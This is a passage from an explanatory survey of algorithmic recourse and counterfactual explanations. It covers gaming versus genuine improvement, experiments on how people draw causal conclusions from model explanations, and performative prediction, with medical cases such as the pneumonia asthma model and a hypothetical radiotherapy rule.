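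which is the probability that a person with the earlier record x_pre has a favourable outcome after action a. *Improvement-focused recourse* is the cheapest action for which γ reaches a chosen level, such as 0.95. For an unvaccinated visitor with symptoms, the equations of the example give cough drops an improvement confidence of only 0.5%, the chance that this visitor never had Covid. Vaccination gets 99.5%, assuming that the visitor's other circumstances stay the same.

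The figure for vaccination is above 91% because the method uses information about this visitor from the earlier record. An analyst who knows the causal diagram but not the equations has to average over everyone who resembles the visitor in the variables that the action does not affect. This example has no such variables, so the average covers all visitors and is 91%.

A person who improves also wants the model to notice. If there are no hidden confounders and the action changes only causes of Y, the best possible predictor stays correct on average for such a group, so the group's average score after the action equals γ. Let t be the cut-off for acceptance and η the share of the group that the model accepts. Accepted people score at most 1 and the others at most t, so γ ≤ η + (1 − η)t, and therefore

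η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t).

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the model accepts at least 90% of the group. The version that uses a person's earlier record has this guarantee only with a special predictor that also takes that record as input.

König and colleagues compared the three kinds of advice in four simulated settings, with 200 people in each of ten runs. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of people who improved, the percentage the original model accepted, and the percentage a refitted model accepted. The refitted model learned from the same data and was about as accurate as the original. Both causal methods used each person's own record and had a target success rate of 95%.

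| Setting | Nearest input | Causal recourse | Improvement-focused recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three inputs, all causes of the outcome | 41 / 100 / 60 | 49 / 100 / 67 | 95 / 100 / 99 |
| Three inputs, one an effect of the outcome | 17 / 98 / 67 | 23 / 100 / 73 | 96 / 98 / 98 |
| Programming skill | 0 / 100 / 76 | 0 / 100 / 66 | 98 / 98 / 98 |
| Covid screening | 0 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 100 / 99 | 95 / 95 / 95 |

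In the two realistic settings, nobody who followed the nearest-input or causal-recourse advice improved, although the original model accepted all of them. In the programming-skill setting, both methods recommended polishing a profile on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code, while improvement-focused recourse recommended getting a degree or more experience. In the first setting, gaming is impossible because every input is a cause, yet fewer than half of the people improved. Advice that aims only at acceptance recommends just enough change to reach the cut-off, and at a cut-off of 0.5 the chance of a good outcome is only about even.

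The results after refitting are more mixed. König and colleagues conclude that other models are unlikely to accept people who follow advice aimed at acceptance, but 60% to 76% of people were still accepted in three settings, and nearly everyone was in the Covid setting.

König and colleagues designed these experiments so that gaming takes little effort, and the results show what can happen in that case. In the programming setting, one more contribution to GitHub took 0.0001 units of effort, and one more unit of experience took 5. Causal recourse required 0.11 units on average and improvement-focused recourse 11.23, about a hundred times as much. König and colleagues also gave the methods the correct causal model, which would rarely be available in practice.

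### Changing the model or contesting its decision

One could instead fault the model for letting visitors gain admission by taking cough drops. Research on *strategic classification* studies how people adapt their inputs to a model, and how to design models so that people benefit more from real improvement than from gaming. In the Covid example, the hospital could ignore symptoms and admit only vaccinated visitors. Taking cough drops would then no longer help visitors get in, but the model's accuracy would fall from 95% to 91%, nearly doubling its errors.

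Whether this is worth it depends on how many people game the model. If everyone with symptoms took cough drops, the original model would admit all visitors and be right about only half of them. According to König and colleagues, Shavit and colleagues found that, except in special cases, a designer cannot fully achieve accurate prediction, incentives for improvement and recovery of the true causal mechanism all at once.

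König and colleagues prefer to change the advice rather than the model, since inputs such as symptoms can be highly predictive. This prevents gaming only if people learn how to game the model from the advice. A visitor can think of hiding a cough with cough drops without any explanation, and in consumer credit the methods for raising a score are public. Lipton notes that the credit-scoring companies FICO and Experian acknowledge that people can manipulate their scores and suggest guides to improving them. People can improve their debt ratio, one input to the score, by asking for higher credit limits while spending as much as before. They can also open new accounts. Neither step changes their ability to repay, and Lipton warns that successful gaming may destroy the score's predictive power.

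A counterfactual explanation cannot by itself distinguish gaming from improvement. Suppose someone owes $3,000 on a card with a $5,000 limit, a debt ratio of 60%, and learns that a ratio of 30% would have led to approval. Paying back $1,500 would achieve this, and so would raising the limit to $10,000. Both actions produce the same recorded ratio, but only the first reduces the debt. The causal model can distinguish the two actions only if it includes the debt and the limit as separate variables.

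König and colleagues allow that gaming may be justified against a model that does something morally questionable. Strategic classification can harm honest applicants, who may have to do more to prove that they qualify.

Another defence of counterfactual explanations is that people need them for purposes other than advice. Someone who wants to contest a decision has to know what the model did, even if the model doesn't reflect how the world works. König and colleagues imagine a model that gives a visitor a high Covid risk because of a spurious association with their country of origin. Recommending another country of origin would be absurd, and improvement-focused recourse would recommend a vaccination instead. But the visitor could complain on the grounds that another country of origin would have lowered the predicted risk.

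Lipton argues that an explanation of a contestable decision should contain claims that somebody can check, and a way to change the decision if those claims are false. If an applicant learns that a balance of $30,000 would have been enough, and the account actually held $32,000, the applicant can ask the lender to correct the record. Causal recourse would be the wrong tool here, because the applicant's finances don't need to change.

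The two uses therefore call for different explanations, and an organisation that offers a single explanation for both will serve at least one of them badly. An explanation for contesting a decision should be faithful to the model and include inputs that nobody can change. Advice should leave those inputs out and be based on the causes of the real outcome.

### When many people follow the advice

Advice can also fail because many people follow it, a special case of predictions that change what they predict. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, study what happens when many rejected applicants act on advice and the organisation then refits its model on data that include them. This is a harder test than the refits in the table above, whose training data included nobody who had followed advice.

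In one hypothetical example, a company uses a model to select programmers for interviews. A master's degree makes applicants better qualified, whereas activity on GitHub is an effect of being qualified. If the company recommends more activity, applicants can use tools that generate it automatically. Activity then stops indicating skill, and once the company refits the model, the model rejects the people who followed the advice.

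König and colleagues prove that if there are no hidden confounders, advice can invalidate itself in only two ways. Either the advice is to change effects of the outcome, or effects of the outcome influence who gets which advice. The second can invalidate even advice to change a cause. In an invented example, half of the applicants have a degree, and 55% of those are qualified. Of the applicants without a degree, 45% are qualified; these are active on GitHub, and the rest are not. Everyone with a degree is active too. The model accepts any group in which at least half are qualified, so it rejects only people with neither a degree nor activity, none of whom are qualified.

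Suppose all the rejected people get a degree and become active. Only 18% of them are then qualified, because the model had rejected those with the least ability to work on their own, which also matters for the job. Their applications look the same as those of the original graduates. If they supply 20% of the data for the next model, the share of qualified people among all graduates drops to about 43%, and the refitted model rejects every graduate, including the original ones. Improvement-focused recourse with a required confidence of 95% would not have recommended the degree, since getting one helps fewer than one in five of these applicants. But it would have had no better recommendation, because a degree is the only cause they can change.

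König and colleagues prove that advice to change only causes remains valid under some conditions, for instance if the equations are linear with additive noise. They also simulated five artificial settings and one based on real college admissions data, where the outcome was the average first-year grade. In the college setting, refitting the model reduced acceptance by nearly 80% both for advice based on the nearest input and for causal recourse. Refitting did not change acceptance for improvement-focused recourse in any setting. As in the 2022 experiments, they chose the costs so that changing an effect was more attractive than changing a cause. Each setting had only one cause and one effect among the inputs.

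When places are limited, a person who genuinely improves may still not be selected. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* gives the example of a competition that selects the ten best participants. If everyone's score rises by five points, the same ten people win.

*Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) studies this problem with a scoring model that never changes. Suppose ten applicants have scores from 1 to 10 and there are four places, so the cut-off is 7. The applicants with 4, 5 and 6 learn that they need a 7, and all three reach it. Those with 8, 9 and 10 still get in, which leaves one place for four people with a score of 7. If the organisation draws lots, each of the four has a 25% chance, including the applicant who had a 7 from the start and was previously certain of a place.

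In experiments on four real and two artificial datasets, Jabbari found that people who aimed at the old cut-off put in effort but were accepted hardly more often than if nobody had acted. Higher targets raised the acceptance rate more but required more effort. On census data about income, allowing people six times as much effort raised the acceptance rate among those initially rejected from 9.6% to 51.4%, and the average effort from 0.05 to 1.11. Giving everyone the same target achieved about the same rate with an average effort of 0.61. Gaming does not cause these failures, because the simulations assume that the relation between people's features and their qualifications stays the same.

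*Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) extends the problem to repeated applications. It trains a system to give advice that accounts for how earlier advice affects the pool of applicants. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) chooses advice jointly for many applicants and organisations, because one person's recourse can change the outcome for others.

Better planning cannot create more places, so if there is room for 40% of applicants, at most two thirds of those initially rejected can get in, and only if everyone initially accepted loses their place. Whoever gives the advice therefore also decides who gets a better chance. On another income dataset, Jabbari's method gave recommendations to 84% of the rejected men who could have reached the old cut-off, but to only 67% of the corresponding women. It raised the acceptance rate by about 23 percentage points among rejected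 men and 11 among rejected women.

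## How people read explanations: experiments on causal beliefs

A counterfactual explanation that is true of the model is bad advice only if people take it as a claim about the world. There is reason to expect that they will, since people often use counterfactuals to talk about causes in everyday speech. A student who says "I would have got high marks if I had had extra time" usually means that the lack of time lowered the marks. Celar and Byrne (2023) report in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* that people who hear or think of a counterfactual become more convinced that its two events are causally related. A counterfactual explanation of a model has the same grammar as these everyday statements but describes only the model's output.

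### Advice about an office plant

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested this by asking people to advise an imaginary friend, Tom, who wants a higher salary. In their first experiment, they randomly divided 93 participants from the UK and Ireland into three groups. The 30 people in the control group heard nothing about AI. The 31 in the prediction group learned that an AI system used nine factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000 a year. The 32 in the explanation group also got a counterfactual explanation for each factor. One was that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

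Some of the factors plausibly affect pay, such as a degree or the choice between the public and private sectors. Others seem irrelevant, such as an office plant or a smart watch, and some look like effects of a high salary, such as expensive clothes or a rented penthouse. For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether people with it would earn more, how confident they were, and whether they would recommend it to Tom as a way to raise his salary. People who rent penthouses probably earn more, but renting one is unlikely to raise his salary, so the recommendation served as the measure of causal belief.

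The groups differed in their recommendations (H(2) = 27, p < 0.001 in a Kruskal-Wallis test, which compares ranks). The explanation group was more willing to recommend the factors than either of the other groups (p < 0.001 for both), while the prediction and control groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.74). The prediction group rated the factors' predictive value higher than the control group did (p = 0.03), but the explanation group's ratings were not significantly higher than the prediction group's (p = 0.36). A stronger belief that the factors predict salary therefore does not seem to account for the extra recommendations. The effect came from seven factors. For the others, degrees and sector, recommendations did not differ significantly between groups, perhaps because they were already high in the control group.

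The effect was small, with group membership accounting for about 3% of the variation, and Tešić and Hahn call the experiment underpowered. The p-values probably also overstate the evidence, because the test seems to have treated each person's nine ratings as independent observations. The usual formula for this effect size is (H − k + 1)/(n − k), where H is the test statistic, k is the number of groups and n is the number of observations. It gives 3% if n is 837, the number of ratings, but 28% if n is 93, the number of people.

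The explanation group also had more information. It learned that each factor alone could change the system's prediction, whereas the prediction group was told explicitly that it did not know how important each factor was. Some of the extra recommendations may be due to this information rather than the counterfactual wording. A fourth group, given the same information in another form, could have separated the two effects. Tom is also imaginary, so recommending a useless plant had no consequences for anyone.

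### A warning about correlation

The second experiment used the same nine factors with 271 new participants, divided into six groups of about 45. Half of the groups saw a warning on its own page, then a reminder before the questions. The explanation group's warning stated that AI systems learn correlations, that the explanations describe these correlations, and that a factor correlated with higher salary does not necessarily cause it.

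Without the warning, the explanation group again recommended the factors more than the prediction group did (p = 0.02), but did not rate them as significantly better predictors (p = 0.31). This time, however, the prediction alone also raised willingness to recommend the factors, compared with the control group. This experiment therefore did not replicate the first one's finding that a prediction leaves causal beliefs unchanged.

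The warning lowered the explanation group's recommendations (p = 0.01) to about the level of the prediction group's (p = 0.63), but they stayed above the control groups'. The warning had no detectable effect on people who saw only a prediction, so it seems to have offset what the explanation added but not what the prediction added. If the analysis again counted each rating separately, p = 0.01 overstates the evidence that the warning works. Participants also answered moments after reading the warning, whereas someone who reads a similar one in a bank's terms and conditions may have forgotten it by the time they decide what to do. Some participants may also have guessed which answers the researchers hoped for.

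The second experiment is a useful replication, but the same researchers ran it with the same materials. The journal labelled the work a proof of concept, tested in one domain. Tešić and Hahn expect an effect at least as large in unfamiliar domains, because explanations consistently raised recommendations for factors that people thought had little to do with salary. They suggest explanations combining several factors might have less influence. Neither experiment tested these predictions.

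### Employment counsellors and SHAP scores

Professionals who make real decisions might read explanations more carefully. From October 2019 to June 2020, 156 counsellors at a public employment service in the European Union used a model that rated each newly registered job seeker's risk of remaining unemployed for at least a year as low, medium or high. At three job centres, 79 counsellors also saw the six features that contributed most to the rating according to SHAP, software for computing Shapley values. At three other centres, 77 counsellors saw only the rating and a risk score. Counsellors kept or replaced the model's rating, then rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

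Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, compared the listed features with the seven that best predicted the counsellors' own final ratings, such as age and receiving a social integration subsidy. Seeing the list raised confidence by 0.28 points more when at least four of the listed features were among these seven than when none were. The difference shrank to 0.03 points when the comparison group included cases with one or two matches. Wan and colleagues argue that counsellors can easily misread such a list. If it includes "over 56", age raised the model's rating, but a counsellor may take this as confirmation that being over 56 keeps people out of work.

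A later analysis by Wan, Belo and colleagues (2023), *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, looked at college education, a feature on which the model and the counsellors seemed to disagree. The model tended to give college-educated people a higher risk, while counsellors tended to lower these people's ratings. Among 5,728 high-risk predictions, counsellors who saw college education on the list were right about 14 percentage points less often than counsellors without lists in comparable cases. When college education was not on the list, the difference was 3.5 points. Most of the additional loss in accuracy came from cases where counsellors overrode the model. Wan and colleagues suggest that the list drew attention to the disputed feature and away from others that mattered.

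These results fit the idea that counsellors read the list as a claim about job seekers, but do not establish it. The researchers did not ask the counsellors what they believed about causes; they inferred these beliefs from regressions on the decisions the counsellors made after seeing the model's rating. A counsellor who understood that the list described the model could still object to a model that gives graduates a higher risk.

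Another limitation is that randomisation was by job centre. There are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so a test that reshuffled whole centres could not give a p-value below 0.05. For the analysis of confidence, Wan and colleagues reshuffled individual cases instead. They argue that differences between the centres are unlikely to explain the effect because it grew with the number of matching features. The follow-up period also included the COVID-19 pandemic, when beliefs formed in a normal labour market may have been unusually unreliable.

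The counsellors knew about unemployment, but they were not experts in machine learning. Technical training does not reliably prevent the mistake either, since *Local Additive Feature Attribution* found causal misreadings of attribution scores in published applied papers. These examples do not show how common the mistake is among experts, or whether a warning would help experts as it helped lay people.

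### Feeling able to change a decision

*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021) compared how well people thought they could act on an explanation with how well they actually could. In the study, 400 adults in France imagined that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. A quarter of them got no explanation. The others got a table of the points that a simple model gave each input, a set of Shapley scores, or counterfactual explanations giving the loan amount and duration at which the decision would change. They rated from 1 to 7 how well they thought they could change their application to get the loan, and how well they thought they could predict the result of a different application. They then answered two test questions on each of these abilities.

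| Explanation | Felt able to get the loan (1–7) | Correct answers on how (out of 2) | Felt able to predict other applications (1–7) | Correct predictions (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.97 | 0.49 | 3.93 | 0.78 |
| Table of points | 4.84 | 1.36 | 5.02 | 1.22 |
| Shapley scores | 4.46 | 0.55 | 4.31 | 0.80 |
| Counterfactual | 4.86 | 1.05 | 4.36 | 0.56 |

People shown Shapley scores felt more able to get the loan, but their answers were hardly better than those of people given no explanation. Such scores do not show what effect a different input value would have. The counterfactual explanations helped people with the two inputs that the explanations mentioned. For other inputs, they made people's predictions worse (p = 0.02), even though people felt more able to predict.

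An answer counted as correct in this test if it would change the algorithm's decision. For the loan amount, the correct answer was to ask for €3,500 instead of €1,000. Common sense suggests the opposite, which may be why people without an explanation did worse than chance. Participants who answered correctly had learned how to change the algorithm's decision, but borrowing more would hardly make them better able to repay. The study did not measure their beliefs about repayment. It was also a preliminary report on one imagined refusal, so other cases might give different results.

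### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues) measured how often people draw conclusions that an explanation does not support. The researchers showed 200 people in the UK four kinds of explanation for a model that predicted the risk of chronic diseases. About four fifths of the participants had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants judged two statements about each explanation, one that it settled and one that it left open, as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". A bar chart of feature importance, for example, shows how much the model relies on body mass index (BMI) overall, but not whether a higher BMI raises or lowers the predicted risk.

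When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, 85% of answers were correct with a plot of the model's decisions as two inputs varied, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with a counterfactual explanation and 50% with a description of the whole model. When it did not, people did much worse. Counterfactual explanations did best, at 39%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. People who drew an unsupported conclusion from the bar chart were more confident than those who recognised that they could not tell. Xuan and colleagues report that in Chromik's (2021) study of a similar problem, users of Shapley explanations for a crowd-lending model overestimated how much they had understood.

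All the statements in Xuan and colleagues' study were about the model, so wrong answers did not necessarily reflect false beliefs about health. Some participants may have applied what they already knew about health to the model. For example, someone who knows that a high BMI raises the risk of diabetes could assume that the model responds in the same way.

### Understanding the model and drawing conclusions about the world

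If people misread explanations, making the explanations more faithful to the model might help. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested how much this improves understanding. They asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify curves. A heatmap highlighted part of each curve, and the researchers varied how much the highlighted part overlapped with the part that determined the classification. After 20 practice cases with feedback, participants predicted 20 more without feedback.

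With full overlap, 69% of the predictions were correct. With 85% overlap, 62.5% were correct, but the difference is too uncertain to show whether such a small loss of correctness matters. With 70% and 55% overlap, 54% and 52.5% were correct, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Correct explanations therefore helped, but even with full overlap, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the cases correctly. Of those 23, only 12 could name the pattern the AI used. Nine described a wrong pattern and two described none, although some may have had trouble describing what they had learned.

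People can also predict a model well for the wrong reasons. An early version of the experiment in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact* (2026) used a social media algorithm that relied on the ratio of likes to views. Many participants accurately predicted its output with rules that had nothing to do with that ratio, and simulations showed that these rules could account for the high accuracy. Accuracy fell when the researchers chose posts without the hidden correlations that had made the rules work. A person's beliefs about a model, like a model's representation of the world, can fit the available cases and fail when something changes.

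Understanding a model better may not correct people's beliefs about the world. In the study by Baer and colleagues, the simulated AI was always right, so a correct explanation of the AI was also correct about the task. They propose varying accuracy about the AI and accuracy about the task separately, for instance by accurately explaining a model that has learned a spurious pattern.

Celar and Byrne tested how well people predicted an AI's decisions and how well they made their own decisions about the cases. In their experiments, one app judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit and another judged whether chemicals were safe. Counterfactual explanations did not help people predict the AI's decisions any more than explanations with "because" did, but they improved the accuracy of people's own decisions more. An explanation can therefore influence judgements about the world without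 giving people a better grasp of the model. However, none of these judgements were about what would happen if somebody intervened.

A direct test would ask the same people about both the model and the world. It could show them an accurate explanation of the model that uses yellow fingertips to predict gum disease, then ask whether scrubbing off the stain would change the prediction and whether it would affect the gums. People who answer yes to both have understood the model but drawn a false conclusion about the world, and a more faithful explanation would not help them. Tešić and Hahn's recommendation question covered only the world, while Xuan and colleagues and Baer and colleagues asked only about the model, so their results cannot show how often people make this mistake.

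## When using a model changes the system it predicts

In the studies of how people read explanations, the participants' conclusions did not affect the system being predicted. But hospitals, banks and employers act on predictions, and this can change the outcomes. A model that was accurate before anyone used it can therefore become inaccurate once it is in use.

### The pneumonia model

Doctors can treat mild pneumonia at home, which costs less and is more comfortable for the patient. Researchers in Pittsburgh looked for a model that would help doctors choose which patients to treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 US hospitals. About 11% of the patients died. The inputs were 46 facts from the start of each hospital stay, such as age,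 blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma.

One method produced readable rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example that a patient with a systolic blood pressure below 60 is at high risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the method also learned the rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Neither of the earlier papers mentions this rule, but Caruana had worked on the original project. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care.

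The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.) The researchers still decided not to try the networks on patients. They assumed the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it. But nobody could read the networks to find out what else needed correcting. If pregnant women also received especially aggressive care, for example, a network might recommend sending them home.

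Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a model that adds up one curve per input and a few terms for pairs of inputs, so that a doctor can inspect each part. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression on the same 14,199 patients, and it again predicted a lower risk for asthma patients. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too received earlier or more aggressive care. The researchers of the 1990s had not noticed these two patterns.

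### A correct prediction and a harmful decision

Asthma leads to intensive care, which prevents deaths. The care is therefore a mediator, and the asthma pattern need not be a case of confounding.

Suppose that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die if they get intensive care and 20% die without it, while 10% of other patients die under their usual care. As long as hospitals keep giving asthma patients intensive care, asthma lowers the risk of death by 5 percentage points. This is a real total effect. It combines the 10-point increase, from 10% to 20%, that asthma would cause without intensive care with the 15-point reduction from that care.

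The prediction for asthma patients combines two quantities:

P(death | asthma) = Σ P(care = c | asthma) × P(death | asthma, care = c),

where the sum runs over the kinds of care c. The first factor describes what the hospital does, and the second what then happens to the patients. All the asthma patients in this example get intensive care, so the result is 1 × 5% + 0 × 20% = 5%. A hospital that uses the prediction to decide who gets intensive care changes the first factor, and the 5% no longer applies.

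Suppose the hospital sees 1,000 patients a year, 100 of them with asthma, and stops giving intensive care to anyone with a predicted risk below 8%. Before the change, 5 asthma patients and 90 others died each year. Afterwards, 20 asthma patients die each year, and total deaths rise from 95 to 110. The model made no statistical error on its training data, but the hospital used its estimate of how many such patients die under existing care to predict how many would die with less care.

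The researchers knew about this gap in general. Their records covered only hospital patients, so Cooper and colleagues state that they had to assume a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Ambrosino and colleagues list the same assumption as a limitation. It probably fails for asthma patients.

"Asthma lowers the predicted risk" is a faithful explanation of this model, and under present care asthma also lowers the patients' actual risk. The explanation can alert a doctor who knows that asthma is dangerous. But it leaves out intensive care, so a reader without that knowledge could take it as a reason to send asthma patients home. It also does not show how high their risk would be at home, because the records contain few or no such cases.

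This makes the model hard to repair by hand. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. In the invented example, a model that ignored asthma would give every patient the average risk of 9.5%, less than half an asthma patient's risk without intensive care. A model retrained without the asthma input might also recover part of the pattern from wheezing, another of the 46 inputs. Redrawing the term could give the right answer, but the expert would have to supply the number.

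Whether the model needs repair depends on how it is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls it a good model for health insurers. An insurer forecasting deaths under present care needs the 5% figure.

Intensive care may not fully explain the asthma pattern. Caruana and colleagues give no death rates by type of care, and Caruana (2017) said in a talk that people with asthma often seek help sooner. That advantage would remain if hospitals withdrew intensive care. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* found that, among intensive care patients with sepsis, 21.6% of those with stable asthma died within 28 days, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma, so admission alone cannot account for the difference. Sepsis is a different condition, and only 125 patients had stable asthma, some of whom may have been less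 ill on arrival. Still, the true gap between care with and without an intensive care bed could be smaller than the invented one.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues stated this problem in a general form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes after somebody deploys a model with parameters θ. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D is the same for every θ. When predictions are performative, D(θ) is the result of an intervention, do(model = θ), and usually nobody knows it in advance.

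A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would predict better on the data that it produces:

θ_S = argmin over θ of E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_S).

It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data that it would itself produce:

θ_O = argmin over θ of E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows the difference. A bank has two equally large groups of borrowers, who would default at rates of 70% and 30% without a model. The bank charges more interest when the predicted risk is higher, which makes default more likely. For each percentage point that a prediction is above or below 50%, the group's default rate rises or falls by a fifth of a point from its rate without a model. If the bank predicts 70% for the first group, 74% default. Retrained on those data, the model predicts 74%,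 and 74.8% default. With repeated retraining, the prediction settles at 75%, where it matches the outcome, so the model is stable.

The optimal model predicts a default risk of about 83% for the first group, but only about 77% of them then default. Its average squared error is still slightly lower than the stable model's (0.183 versus 0.188), because using it pushes the two groups' default rates further apart and makes their behaviour easier to predict. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call this *steering*, as opposed to learning.

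Neither property means that people are better off. If a group's death rate always matched the published prediction, predictions of 0%, 50% and 100% would all be stable and perfectly calibrated, meaning that the predicted share of people dies. Predicting 50% would give the largest possible squared error, 0.25. This illustrates a theorem by Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, that a forecast can pass every test of calibration and still have the worst possible error. Predicting 0% or 100% would give an error of zero, so both are optimal, although everybody lives in one case and everybody dies in the other. The loss favors the first only if it also counts the deaths themselves. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) includes outcomes in the loss, using a model that predicts the outcome from a person's features and the decision about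 them. The same model can be used to find the best decision for various goals.

Repeated retraining does not always lead to a stable model. In the pneumonia example, the hospital's records after the change show that 20% of asthma patients died. A model refitted to the latest year therefore rates them as high-risk, so they get intensive care again and 5% die. The next model rates them as low-risk, so with yearly refits, asthma patients would lose intensive care every second year.

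Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. ε limits how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit, γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from the best ones, and β measures how strongly the slope of the loss depends on the data. A cut-off at 8% breaks the condition because an arbitrarily small change in a prediction can change the care a whole group receives.

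No single prediction for asthma patients can come true under this rule. Any prediction up to 8% leads to a death rate of 20%, and any higher prediction leads to 5%. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that such reactions made accurate economic forecasting impossible. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in the 1950s that a correct public forecast always exists if the outcome responds continuously to it. Perdomo removes the need for continuity by letting the forecaster randomise. If the hospital's model gave a random fifth of asthma patients a risk just below 8% and the others a risk just above it, the death rate would be 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%. The forecast would pass a test that cannot separate two almost equal predictions, but 8 of the 100 patients would die, compared with 5 if the model gave them all a risk above 8%.

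Recent work makes stability easier to reach. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad class of algorithms converges to stability regardless of how the data respond to the model. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) tries to reach stability with few deployments, since deploying a new model often costs far more than collecting data. A hospital would still have to check whether the stable model is good for patients. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that such a model produces never give a reason to replace it.

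### Harmful predictions that stay accurate

The pneumonia model's failure would be visible, because 20% of asthma patients would die instead of the predicted 5%. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes models that harm patients while still looking accurate.

In their hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to give it only to those likely to live longest. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour. Patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding it from the patients it helps most. The following table adds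 invented survival rates, with equal numbers of patients in each group.

| | Before: everyone treated | After: only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Survival, all patients | 50% | 40% |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The argument behind the example has four steps:

1. The new rule changes treatment for only one group, so only that group's outcomes can change.
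2. The group that loses treatment already had the worse prognosis.
3. If the treatment was helping this group, its outcomes get worse, and the gap between the groups widens.
4. AUC measures how well the model separates those who survive from those who die. A wider gap makes them easier to separate, so AUC rises.

None of these steps depends on the model's initial accuracy, so a high AUC on old records, even records from other hospitals, does not protect against them.

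The reverse can also happen. Suppose 30% of one group and 10% of an equally large group will have a heart attack, and a doctor gives a new drug to the first group, which lowers its rate to 10%. The model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.50. It now appears useless because acting on it worked, and a hospital that judged it by accuracy might withdraw it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues list what a change in AUC means in each situation:

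| Earlier practice | New rule | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat those with a good prognosis | harm | benefit |
| Treat no one | Treat those with a good prognosis | benefit | harm |
| Treat everyone | Treat those at high risk | benefit | harm |
| Treat no one | Treat those at high risk | harm | benefit |

The table applies only if the model distinguishes just two groups, the mix of patients stays the same, and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. It does not cover the pneumonia case, because hospitals already treated asthma patients differently. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table for judging past deployments that nobody tested properly, and do not recommend relying on it for new ones.

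Checking calibration as well as AUC would expose the change in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if the new rule changes nobody's treatment or changes it only where treatment makes no difference. Such a model does not help with treatment decisions. Poor calibration after deployment can mean that patients did better or worse, depending on the direction of the error.

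The usual response to poor calibration is to refit the model, but that would make matters worse here. The refitted model predicts 60% and 20%, both correct under the new rule. The hospital continues to refuse radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, and their survival rate stays at 20%. The model is now accurate, calibrated and performatively stable, but the new records contain no treated patients from this group, so nobody can tell from them that the rule is a mistake.

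*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar problem with a machine that does the work of the lungs. If doctors withhold it from patients whose predicted survival is below 10%, including people who have had a stem-cell transplant, the technology could improve enough to be worthwhile for transplant patients without anybody finding out. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that a prediction hinders learning even when it does not change the outcome. Some patients would have died even with treatment. In the records, their deaths look the same as deaths caused by withholding treatment, and both seem to confirm the prediction.

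These examples are hypothetical, and van Amsterdam and colleagues used only simulated data. In their simulations, harmful models kept their AUC or improved it, sometimes by more than 0.1, without unusually large treatment effects. The problem is therefore plausible in ordinary medicine, but the simulations don't estimate how often it occurs. Doctors do make this kind of decision. They use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer partly to avoid treating patients with a poor prognosis too aggressively.

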